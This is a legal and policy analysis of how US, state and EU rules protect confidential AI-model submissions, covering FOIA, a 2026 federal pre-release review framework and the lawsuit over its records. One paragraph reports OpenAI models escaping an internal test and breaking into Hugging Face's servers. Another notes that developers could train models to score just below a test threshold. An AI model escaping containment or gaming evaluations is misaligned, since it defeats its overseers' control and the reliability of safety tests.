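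According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws*, Congress added the rule because secrecy clauses had multiplied and many people feared that agencies would use them to withhold too much. Requiring the citation makes legislators state openly that they are limiting FOIA. Courts enforce the rule strictly. In a 2015 case described in the DOJ's guide to Exemption 3, a judge held that the immigration agency ICE could not use a 2014 federal cybersecurity law under the exemption because the law did not contain the citation.

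A new law can sometimes protect information that an agency already holds. Courts have applied new secrecy statutes to pending requests and lawsuits if they found that Congress intended this. An AI developer that submits data now could therefore benefit from a later statute, but it would run the risk that Congress never passes one that covers its data.

The President generally cannot create an Exemption 3 protection by executive order, because the exemption covers only material exempted "by statute". Otherwise, the executive branch could excuse itself from a disclosure law that Congress wrote to bind it. Two appeals courts have recognized a narrow exception where the President used a power granted by Congress to keep a lapsed statute's protections for export license information in force. An order on AI testing would need similar statutory support to create an Exemption 3 protection. It could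 also lead to the classification of some test results, which would bring them under Exemption 1.

A contract cannot create the exemption either, unless a statute gives its promise of secrecy legal force. CAISI and Cedar cannot agree to remove a journalist's rights under FOIA. At least two courts have accepted confidentiality clauses in legal assistance treaties, so a treaty on AI testing might qualify, but the 2024 memorandum of understanding between the United States and Britain is not a treaty.

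The table compares the general rules with section 7A(h).

| | Default law | Section 7A(h) |
|---|---|---|
| Public requests | The agency may withhold private commercial information under Exemption 4 if it foresees harm from release. | Exemption 3 covers everything the company filed, whether or not release would cause harm. |
| Voluntary release | The Trade Secrets Act forbids the release of business secrets unless a statute or valid regulation authorizes it. | The agencies may not make any of the filing public, except in legal proceedings. |
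| Other agencies | No general ban on sharing; neither *Chrysler* nor *Monsanto* decided how far the Trade Secrets Act limits it. | The antitrust agencies do not share filings without a waiver. |
| Remedies | The company can sue to block an unlawful release. It may receive compensation if the government breaks an explicit promise. Employees who disclose business secrets can face prosecution. | The section sets no penalty or damages of its own. The company can use the same remedies as under default law, and the statute supplies the explicit promise. |

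## The 2026 federal pre-release framework and the lawsuit over its records

In 2026 the US government set up a program by executive order to examine powerful AI models before their release. Congress passed no secrecy clause like section 7A(h) for it, so developers who take part rely on the general law of business secrets and on whatever officials have promised them. The government refuses to publish the document that should contain those promises.

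### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on June 2, 2026. Much of it concerns defending government computers and essential services. Section 3, which covers AI models, gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers.

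A model is a "covered frontier model" if its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how officials reached their decision. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model "covered".

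Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. Public release comes after the release to partners. The order does not specify whether "access" means a copy of the weights or use of the model on the developer's own computers.

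Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, permit or approval for releasing a model. The government keeps its powers under other laws. On June 12, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used export controls against Anthropic, giving it ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide, and the bureau lifted the controls on June 30. Developers can still decline a voluntary review, but they now know how quickly the government can act when a model worries officials.

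### Legal force of the promised protections

Section 3(b)(ii) makes the government's access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". These requirements cover more risks than section 7A(h), which deals only with publication. The cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements are meant to prevent theft. The word "use" seems to call for limits on how the government uses what it receives, a protection merging companies do not get. Such limits could stop the NSA from breaking into foreign networks with a model it is reviewing.

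But the order does not say what any of these requirements should contain. The word "appropriate" leaves that to the officials who write the framework, who could satisfy the order with quite weak terms.

Developers also cannot enforce the order, because under section 5(c) it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government or its employees. Suppose Cedar, the invented AI developer, gives reviewers a report on how its model's safeguards fail, and one reviewer passes it to a colleague who is investigating Cedar. Cedar could complain to the White House, which can discipline the official, but it could not sue for a breach of the order. A president can revoke the order at any time. The order also cannot stop a congressional committee from demanding Cedar's report, and it cannot create protection under Exemption 3.

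Cedar would still have the default protections of the Trade Secrets Act and Exemption 4. It might also be able to claim damages if an agency broke a signed agreement, provided the official who signed it had authority to commit the government.

The Federal Technology Transfer Act, which governs research agreements between companies and federal laboratories, could add to these protections. The DOJ lists it as an Exemption 3 statute. It protects the trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a company supplies under such an agreement. It also lets the laboratory withhold some results of the joint work for up to five years, which might protect test scores that government staff produced themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, often signs these agreements, but the order does not require reviewers to use them.

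### A framework for invited companies

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework was supposed to spell out the protections in section 3(b)(ii), and the order did not designate it as classified. An unnamed White House official told Axios on August 3 that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

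The next day, White House staff went through the framework with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would learn the details. At least three had already seen a draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarized a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent joint comments. They wanted to keep comparing versions of a product (A/B testing) without government interference, and the White House agreed.

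People who had attended briefings described some of the framework's contents to the press, and Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) collects these reports. A covered model is apparently a closed-source system with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, though the framework does not clearly define either standard. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log every use. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

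If these reports are right, the framework treats theft as a serious risk. The reports include much less detail about how officials may use the information they collect or how long they may keep it.

The framework reportedly excludes open models, whose weights developers publish for anyone to download. These developers have less reason to fear that a reviewer will leak the weights, because they plan to release them anyway. But the security argument for reviewing an open model is at least as strong as it is for a closed one, since the developer cannot withdraw published weights if officials later find a dangerous capability.

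### From the August request to the September suit

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent nearly identical FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. The letters, published as *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), asked for the framework's complete text, the identities of the participants and the legal authority the government relied on.

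The requests also covered a second program, GOLD EAGLE, which the White House had announced on July 14. It is a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 had called for it. The announcement did not name any participating companies or cite a statute authorizing the program.

Protect Democracy asked for expedited processing, which FOIA offers when the public urgently needs information and the requester's main activity is distributing it. An agency has ten days to decide whether to expedite a request. On the tenth day, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office asked Protect Democracy to submit its request another way. The other two agencies did not reply.

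Protect Democracy sued all four agencies on September 1 in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., three days before the ordinary deadline for most of the requests. It asked the judge to order them to finish searching by September 15 and to release the records, with a *Vaughn* index of anything they withheld, by September 30. In its memorandum, the group acknowledged that courts seldom issue such early orders in FOIA cases, but it cited several cases in which they had, including one about records on an impeachment trial then in progress.

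Protect Democracy based its argument for urgency partly on the pace of AI releases. Developers were launching new models every few weeks or months, so several could go through the review before an ordinary FOIA case ended. The group also said that Congress would soon have to decide whether to renew the law protecting companies that share information through GOLD EAGLE, and that California legislators were voting on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

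The judge did not have to settle this immediately, because the two sides reached an agreement. In a joint report to the court on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026): the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE that agencies had given AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce the main documents despite the agreement.

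### The October index

On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director sent a letter and index on behalf of all four defendants. The defendants had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld them all, saying they could not separate out any part for release.

| Records | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
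| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index includes nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6.

The government's case is strongest on the draft order, because Exemption 5 covers drafts and this one dates from nine days before the president signed the final version. The draft also includes discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice. But the government cited this draft as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The published order refers only to "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", so the public still cannot find out which law, if any, the government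 is relying on.

Exemption 5 is a much weaker basis for withholding the framework itself. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that the exemption does not protect the final rules an agency applies. The framework's title and date suggest a finished document, and officials discussed it with companies four days after that date. The government also claims the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., rejected that claim for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, because officials had circulated it well beyond the president's close advisers.

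Exemption 1 may be more useful to the government. The letter says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and judges usually defer to such assessments. Oddly, officials now treat as classified a document that a White House official described as unclassified in August. But an unnamed official's remark probably does not bind the government in court, and the classification rules let an agency classify a document after someone has requested it, provided a senior official supervises the decision for each document. The judge may ask when the document was classified and whether everyone at the companies who read the framework had a security clearance.

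The 28 messages are all emails except for one letter from the Commerce Department. The earliest is dated five weeks before officials finished the framework, so officials were approving trusted partners before the rules were complete. The government says it took the partners' names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes.

Customer lists are a standard example of what Exemption 4 protects, because a competitor could use one to approach the customers. The argument is weaker for any partner that has publicly announced its early access. It also does not explain why the government withheld the messages' standard wording and the names of the developers who received them. In the Bloomberg case, the judge made the FTC release the standard wording of its warning letters and the names of filers that were already public. Exemption 1 could justify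 withholding more here, but the government would have to show that these details are themselves sensitive.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

For Exemption 3, the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress passed to encourage companies to warn each other and the government about cyberattacks. The act protects "cyber threat indicators," which describe an attack or a weakness (such as malicious code or a flaw in a program), and "defensive measures," which are techniques for detecting or blocking attacks.

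A company that shares such information under the Act's rules is protected from lawsuits over the sharing and keeps its trade secret rights. If it gives the information to agencies, they must withhold it from the public "without discretion". This clause cites Exemption 3, so it satisfies the rule for secrecy laws passed after 2009. The Act also generally bars regulators from using the information in an enforcement action over a company's lawful activities.

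These are strong protections, but they do not seem to fit the records in the index. The secrecy clause covers indicators and defensive measures shared with the federal government, whereas officials sent the framework to companies. The framework might describe some defensive measures, such as how to secure a model during the review, but that would justify redacting those passages rather than withholding all seven pages. A list of customers does not describe an attack or a way of stopping one, although the government could argue that the companies supplied it as part of a wider exchange about cyber threats.

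No court appears to have accepted the 2015 Act under Exemption 3. The DOJ's July 2026 list omits it, but the list leaves out laws that courts have not yet considered as well as those they have rejected. The list includes a 1959 law protecting information about the NSA's functions, which might have been a better basis for withholding anything that reveals how the agency assesses models. Bot Mutiny's account of the letter mentions only the 2015 Act.

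The Act would work better for some of what developers send to the government. If Cedar's model finds a flaw in a widely used program and Cedar reports it through GOLD EAGLE, the report is clearly a cyber threat indicator. A method of getting past a model's safeguards is a harder case, because the Act is about attacks on computer systems, and persuading a model to write malicious code may not count as such an attack. Weights and training details would rarely qualify as cyber threat indicators.

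Another weakness is that the Act keeps expiring. Congress set it to expire after ten years, and it first lapsed on September 30, 2025, for about six weeks. By November 2026 it had lapsed twice and was due to expire again on December 11, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the cyber threat-sharing law through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The House included a ten-year extension in its annual defense bill. But Senator Rand Paul, whose committee is responsible for the law, insists that a long renewal must include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

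If the Act lapsed, it would still protect information that companies shared while it was in force, but new reports would be less safe. At the launch of GOLD EAGLE, a senior official said that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Section 7A(h) has no expiry date, so merging companies don't face the same risk of a lapse.

### The dispute over secret rules

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller and open-source AI companies fear the secrecy will help their largest competitors. The companies that commented on the draft could plan their releases around it. A smaller developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, but it cannot prepare for a month-long review without knowing what it involves. Being left out of the framework gives open-source developers more freedom, but they may have no way to become trusted partners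 and get early access to other companies' models.

The choice of trusted partners affects businesses that do not make AI. A bank with early access to a powerful model can find and repair flaws in its software before attackers have the same tool. Its competitors may not know they could have applied. Protect Democracy argues that the public cannot tell whether officials choose partners for good reasons or because of favoritism. It has not shown that favoritism occurred, but the government withheld the records it would need to check.

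Secrecy also makes it harder for outside experts to find mistakes in the review. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By late August, OpenAI and two independent research groups had published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Protect Democracy's complaint contrasts these public accounts with the federal review, where outsiders do not know whether officials test for the same behavior. If the tests had a gap, outsiders could not tell officials about it, and a developer improving its safeguards could not find out whether its changes would satisfy the reviewers.

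The security case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. If the government published them, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold without making it much less dangerous. A foreign intelligence service could learn which kinds of attack worry American officials most. Protect Democracy accepts this and says in its complaint that it is not asking for the classified tests or thresholds.

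There is also a reasonable case for temporarily keeping the trusted partners' names secret. A list of organizations that can already use an unreleased model would help anyone trying to steal it, because some of those organizations will have weaker security than the developer. That reason mostly disappears once the model is on general sale.

The case for withholding is weakest for the basic procedure. Knowing that a review lasts 30 days, or how a company can apply to be a trusted partner, would not help anyone attack a computer. Some of this information is already in the executive order and press reports. Unless the framework is far more technical than those reports suggest, the government could remove any passages about the security of the review site and publish the rest.

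### Merger review as a comparison

Merger law has the opposite arrangement, in which the filings are secret but the rules are public. Lawyers for Alder, the invented hospital software company, can look up the filing threshold, the form, the waiting period and the text of section 7A(h) before they contact the FTC. Cedar has to approach the government before it can learn the rules for its own review, including how officials will protect what it tells them, so it may decide not to approach them. Publishing the confidentiality terms would therefore serve the program's purpose, even if the government kept everything else secret.

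Public rules also let companies challenge the government without revealing their secrets. Business groups persuaded a Texas court to strike down the FTC's longer merger form by arguing about its costs and benefits, without any company having to disclose a filing. Similar groups could not easily challenge the AI framework, because they have not seen it and the government can argue that participation is voluntary.

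FOIA requires agencies to publish their general rules and policies in the Federal Register, whether or not anyone asks for them. An agency may not use an unpublished rule or policy against a person who had no actual notice of it. The government could argue that a voluntary framework imposes no obligations, or that one of FOIA's exemptions covers it. The companies at the August meeting had notice of the framework, so a developer that was not invited would have a better argument if officials ever tried to hold it to the framework's terms.

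## AI disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union, and bills in Congress

California, New York and the European Union have passed AI disclosure laws whose terms are public, unlike those of the federal framework. The two states collect short reports and protect them mainly by exempting them from public records requests. The European Commission can demand far more, including access to a model's weights, but it also has stricter duties to protect what it receives. A bill in the US Senate would require developers to give weights to the federal government on request, and it has no confidentiality clause.

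### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

Most of the disclosures that SB 53 requires are to the public rather than to the state. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risks, secures unreleased weights and responds to incidents. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

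The developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. No official approves the redactions, and the act does not expressly let the state demand the unredacted text. The attorney general could seek it in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one.

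Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. The theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so Cedar, the invented AI developer, would not have to report that intruders had copied its best model if nobody was hurt.

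Neither report includes weights, and an incident report needs little more than a date and a "short and plain" description. A leak would therefore do limited damage, but officials must rely on the developer's own account of its tests. The act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It also protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general or a federal authority, and whose reports could include details the company would have redacted.

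The office must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to the internal-use reports to staff with "a specific need to know". Both kinds of report, and those from employees, are "exempt from the California Public Records Act", so a journalist cannot force their release. But the AI disclosure law does not expressly forbid officials to publish a report on their own initiative. Representative Rodino wanted merger filings to have both an exemption from public records requests and a ban on publication by officials.

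The legislature based the secrecy on a finding that publishing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not mention protecting the companies from harm, which was Senator Hruska's argument in 1976.

The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but they do not have to notify the developer or get its consent. Once a federal agency has a copy, anyone can request it under FOIA. California's exemption would not apply there, because only a federal statute can qualify under Exemption 3. The agency would need Exemption 4 or another ground to withhold the report.

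SB 53 sets no penalty for an official who leaks a report. Its civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers.

From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual report that combines and anonymizes information about incidents, although anonymity is hard to keep with so few frontier developers.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, then rewrote it to resemble California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, Senate Bill 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), has the same thresholds as SB 53 and largely the same rules on published frameworks and redactions. Like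 SB 53, it does not require developers to submit weights.

The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. Large developers must also register with the office, and those that are privately held must name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company.

New York's confidentiality terms are slightly looser than California's. The office must take "all reasonable precautions" to restrict internal-use reports to staff "authorized to know the information". It has discretion to share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, whereas California's sharing clause does not mention the summaries. New York's officials "may consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before sharing a report, while California's must consider them.

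The office must also consider sending reports to New York's attorney general, who can sue large developers for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that describes an incident candidly may therefore supply evidence against itself. Like California's law, the act has no penalty for officials who leak.

New York exempts the reports from its public records law, even after the office passes a report to another government body. The exemption protects a report sent to another New York agency, but a state legislature cannot exempt a federal agency from FOIA.

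The exemption also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It covers reports on internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. In California's law, the corresponding duty and the redaction rules are in the same section, so the New York drafters may have moved the duty without correcting the reference. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but a requester could argue that it doesn't cover the reports. Section 7A(h) avoids this problem by covering everything a company files under the HSR Act.

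New York's office can also adopt regulations, and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more. Developers therefore know from the start that the state may later require more information to be made public. Under the reasoning in *Monsanto*, that notice would make it harder for them to claim compensation if the state did so.

Illinois has passed a similar law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which also requires annual audits from 2028. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor and show it unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and forbid notes or copies. The state receives a redacted audit report, so the private auditor sees more than officials do. This lowers the risk of a government leak, but officials have to trust an auditor chosen and paid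 by the developer.

### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, requires the Commission, national regulators and everyone else involved in applying the Act to "respect the confidentiality of information and data obtained in carrying out their tasks". They must protect trade secrets and source code in particular, except where EU trade secrets law allows disclosure, such as to expose wrongdoing in the public interest.

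Article 78 also limits regulators to requesting data that is "strictly necessary" to assess a risk and exercise their powers. They must protect the data with "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

The limits on sharing are less strict. Regulators can exchange information and warnings with each other across EU borders. Where necessary, they can also give confidential information to regulators outside the EU under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. They do not need the developer's consent. The Commission could therefore send a developer's test results to an American regulator if the two had such an arrangement, whereas the FTC would need a waiver to send a company's merger filing to the Commission.

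Article 78 does not exempt AI records from a 2001 regulation that gives people in the EU a right to ask for the Commission's documents. The Commission must refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favors release. In a 2012 case brought by the publisher Éditions Odile Jacob, the EU's Court of Justice let the Commission presume that releasing documents from a merger investigation would cause such harm. A developer could argue for the same presumption in AI cases.

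The AI Act sets no penalty for an official who leaks. The EU's founding treaties forbid officials from disclosing professional secrets, even after they leave their jobs, and let injured companies and individuals claim damages from the EU. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half the losses of Stanley Adams, who had informed on the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. The Commission had given Roche documents that let it identify him. A developer would have the added difficulty of proving who leaked its information and what the leak cost.

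### The Commission's access to models

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand the technical documentation developers must keep on how they designed, trained and tested a model, along with any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the maximum fine as 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

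Article 92 lets the Commission request access through application programming interfaces, which let one program send requests to another, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention weights, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) does. The regulation entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under the regulation, the access the Commission requests may include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It can extend to everything the developer's employees can see.

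Each request must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline, and the access must suit the evaluation's purpose. A developer could therefore object that the Commission does not need the weights to measure, for example, how often a model refuses dangerous requests. The developer would have less ground to object if the Commission wanted to know whether further training could remove those refusals.

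The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the developer could see the test questions and prepare its next model for them. But the developer would also need those logs to notice someone copying its weights through an evaluator's account. The US framework, by contrast, reportedly requires developers to log every use of a model under review.

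Outside experts can carry out evaluations for the Commission. They must promise to keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols, and the Commission can dismiss them if they do not. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The rules do not automatically exclude someone who has recently worked for a competitor, but the developer can raise concerns about the Commission's choice.

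More people may see the information if the Commission starts proceedings to fine a developer. Suppose the Commission is considering fining Cedar, and the Commission's file includes a rival's safety report. Cedar's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full report, although the Commission can withhold it in exceptional cases. They may not show it to Cedar's staff. If one of those experts joins Cedar or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation, the expert must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. The rules do not forbid the move, even though the expert will still remember what was in the report.

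In such proceedings the Commission may also disclose a business secret if it finds an "overriding interest" in disclosure. It must first give the owner a week to object. If the owner objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week. This notice is binding, unlike the 10 days' notice that the antitrust agencies promise "whenever possible", but it leaves the owner very little time to ask a court to intervene.

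### Bills in Congress

On the day California enacted SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, provide information that could include their code, training data, weights and details of how they trained the model. A developer that did not comply could not release its model, even as open source, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

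The bill has no confidentiality clause. It does not limit who in the Department of Energy may read the submissions or where officials may send them, and it does not require the department to secure or return the model weights. The department has more experience than most agencies in guarding secrets because it runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, but nothing in the bill requires it to treat model weights with the same care.

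Existing law would fill some of the gaps. The bill provides for "classified" testing, so Exemption 1 would probably protect many of the results. Exemption 4 would cover commercial secrets, though the *Critical Mass* rule for voluntary submissions would not apply, because submission would be compulsory. The bill also calls for independent outside assessments, but the Trade Secrets Act applies mainly to federal employees, so an outside assessor who leaked unclassified information might not violate it.

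Developers might worry even more about how the government would use the material. The program is meant to inform Congress, and one of its tasks is to develop options for government control of AI, "including potential nationalization". Cedar would have to supply evidence that legislators could use to decide whether to take over its business.

Congress could fix the secrecy problem with a short amendment modeled on section 7A(h), plus the citation of Exemption 3 that new laws need.

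By September 2026 senators were discussing a broader bill and considering whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also allow the government to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also went to the Commerce Committee.

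Any power to demand proof of safety would put test results and security plans in government files, so these proposals need confidentiality terms as much as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would temporarily suspend state AI laws. Legislators would have to make clear that the states' secrecy rules still protect reports developers have already filed, even if developers no longer have to file new ones.

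### The clauses beside section 7A(h)

| | Section 7A(h) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material submitted | Deal papers and answers to later requests | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risks | Same as SB 53, plus ownership details | Technical documents; access to the model | Code, data and training details on request |
| Weights | Not part of a normal filing | No | No | Access on request | Yes, on request |
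| Readers | Antitrust agencies; Congress | Staff who need to know, for internal-use reports | Authorized staff, for internal-use reports | Regulators and appointed experts | No limit stated |
| Public requests | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Refused if harmful, unless a public interest prevails | Default law |
| Release by officials | Banned, except in legal proceedings | No express ban | No express ban | Confidential, with exceptions | Default law |
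| Redaction by the company | Legally privileged material only | Yes, in published documents | Yes, in published documents | Yes, in versions for other parties | None stated |
| Sharing | Waiver needed, except for Congress | State bodies and the federal government | Other government bodies | EU regulators; foreign ones under an arrangement | No limit stated |
| Security duty | None | "Necessary" precautions for internal-use reports | "Reasonable" precautions for internal-use reports | Cybersecurity and deletion | None |
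| Penalty for a leak | None of its own | None | None | None of its own | None |

Section 7A(h) protects against publication more strongly than the California, New York and EU laws do. Officials in California and New York have more discretion to release a report, and the European Commission can weigh a developer's secrets against other interests.

Redaction gives a developer control over what regulators see that merging companies do not have. If Alder, the invented hospital software company, could black out its prediction of an 8% price increase as a trade secret, the FTC would lose its best evidence. SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow redactions only in published documents, but the states do not routinely receive the full versions, so an unjustified redaction may go unnoticed. A reviewer who saw the full text in confidence could check the developer's safety claims without exposing its secrets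 to competitors.

The newer laws do better on security than section 7A(h), which has no rules on it. A developer handing over model weights would get more practical protection from the EU's cybersecurity and deletion rules than from any ban on publication. But the EU's requirement of "adequate and effective" cybersecurity is a vague standard for protecting something a foreign intelligence service wants to steal.

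The EU also restricts the use of information slightly more than California and New York do. The Commission may collect only what it needs and must delete it afterwards, and lawyers who read a rival's documents in a case may use them only for that case or related ones. But the Commission can still use a developer's own test results to fine it, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act prevents the state from using a developer's reports in a penalty case. A legislature that wanted developers to be more candid could adopt a limit on enforcement like the one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The limit would probably have to exclude false statements and serious negligence, or a developer could report a danger simply to avoid being punished for it.

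## Model weights: inspection without handing over a copy

A ban on disclosure binds the officials who hold a secret but does not stop an intruder from copying it from their server, because the intruder is already breaking the law and may work for a foreign government. A developer that gives model weights to a reviewer therefore has to trust the reviewer's computer security as well as its promise of confidentiality.

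### Two breaches of government files

From January 23 to 26, 2024, an intruder had access to the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system that chemical plants had used to report to the federal government. The system belonged to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps other federal agencies defend their networks. The intruder got in through flaws in an Ivanti remote-access device. On January 19, CISA had ordered agencies to protect their Ivanti devices, which it knew were vulnerable.

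In a letter to the companies, CISA (2024) listed what the intruder might have read. The files described which dangerous chemicals each plant held, where the plant thought its security was weak, and how it planned to protect itself. The system also held personal details that companies had submitted so the government could check workers and visitors for links to terrorism. Grassley (2025), a US senator who was pressing CISA for answers, released a government notice to Congress that put the number of these people at 506,191. Federal law restricted disclosure of the security plans, but this did not keep the intruder out of the system.

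CISA had encrypted the files and found no evidence that anyone had taken them. But it told Congress that it could not rule out theft "with a high degree of confidence", because it had limited visibility into an "antiquated" system. The system also contained copies of the encryption keys, although CISA believed the intruder could not have seen them.

CISA took the system offline on January 26, but its letter to the companies is dated June 20. CISA had no contact details for the people who had been checked for terrorist ties, so it asked the companies to warn them voluntarily, without compensation. In March 2025, Grassley was still asking whether the intruder had taken the personal data. Companies had stopped submitting files in July 2023, so a deletion deadline like the one Colorado sets for merger papers might have left the intruder much less to find.

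A breach of the federal courts' electronic filing system, which became public in 2025, was probably more damaging. According to Bloomberg News' *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025), the hackers had access for several years and searched specifically for sealed documents. They used stolen login details and a flaw in an outdated server. Two people familiar with the matter said investigators had found evidence of a Russian state-sponsored group. The courts had discovered an earlier breach in 2020, but they did not announce until May 2025 that they had begun to require proof of identity beyond a password.

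The hackers were interested in cases about espionage, fraud, money laundering and foreign agents, not mergers. But if the FTC sued to stop Alder, the hypothetical hospital software company, from buying its rival, Alder's sealed board memo would go into the same filing system.

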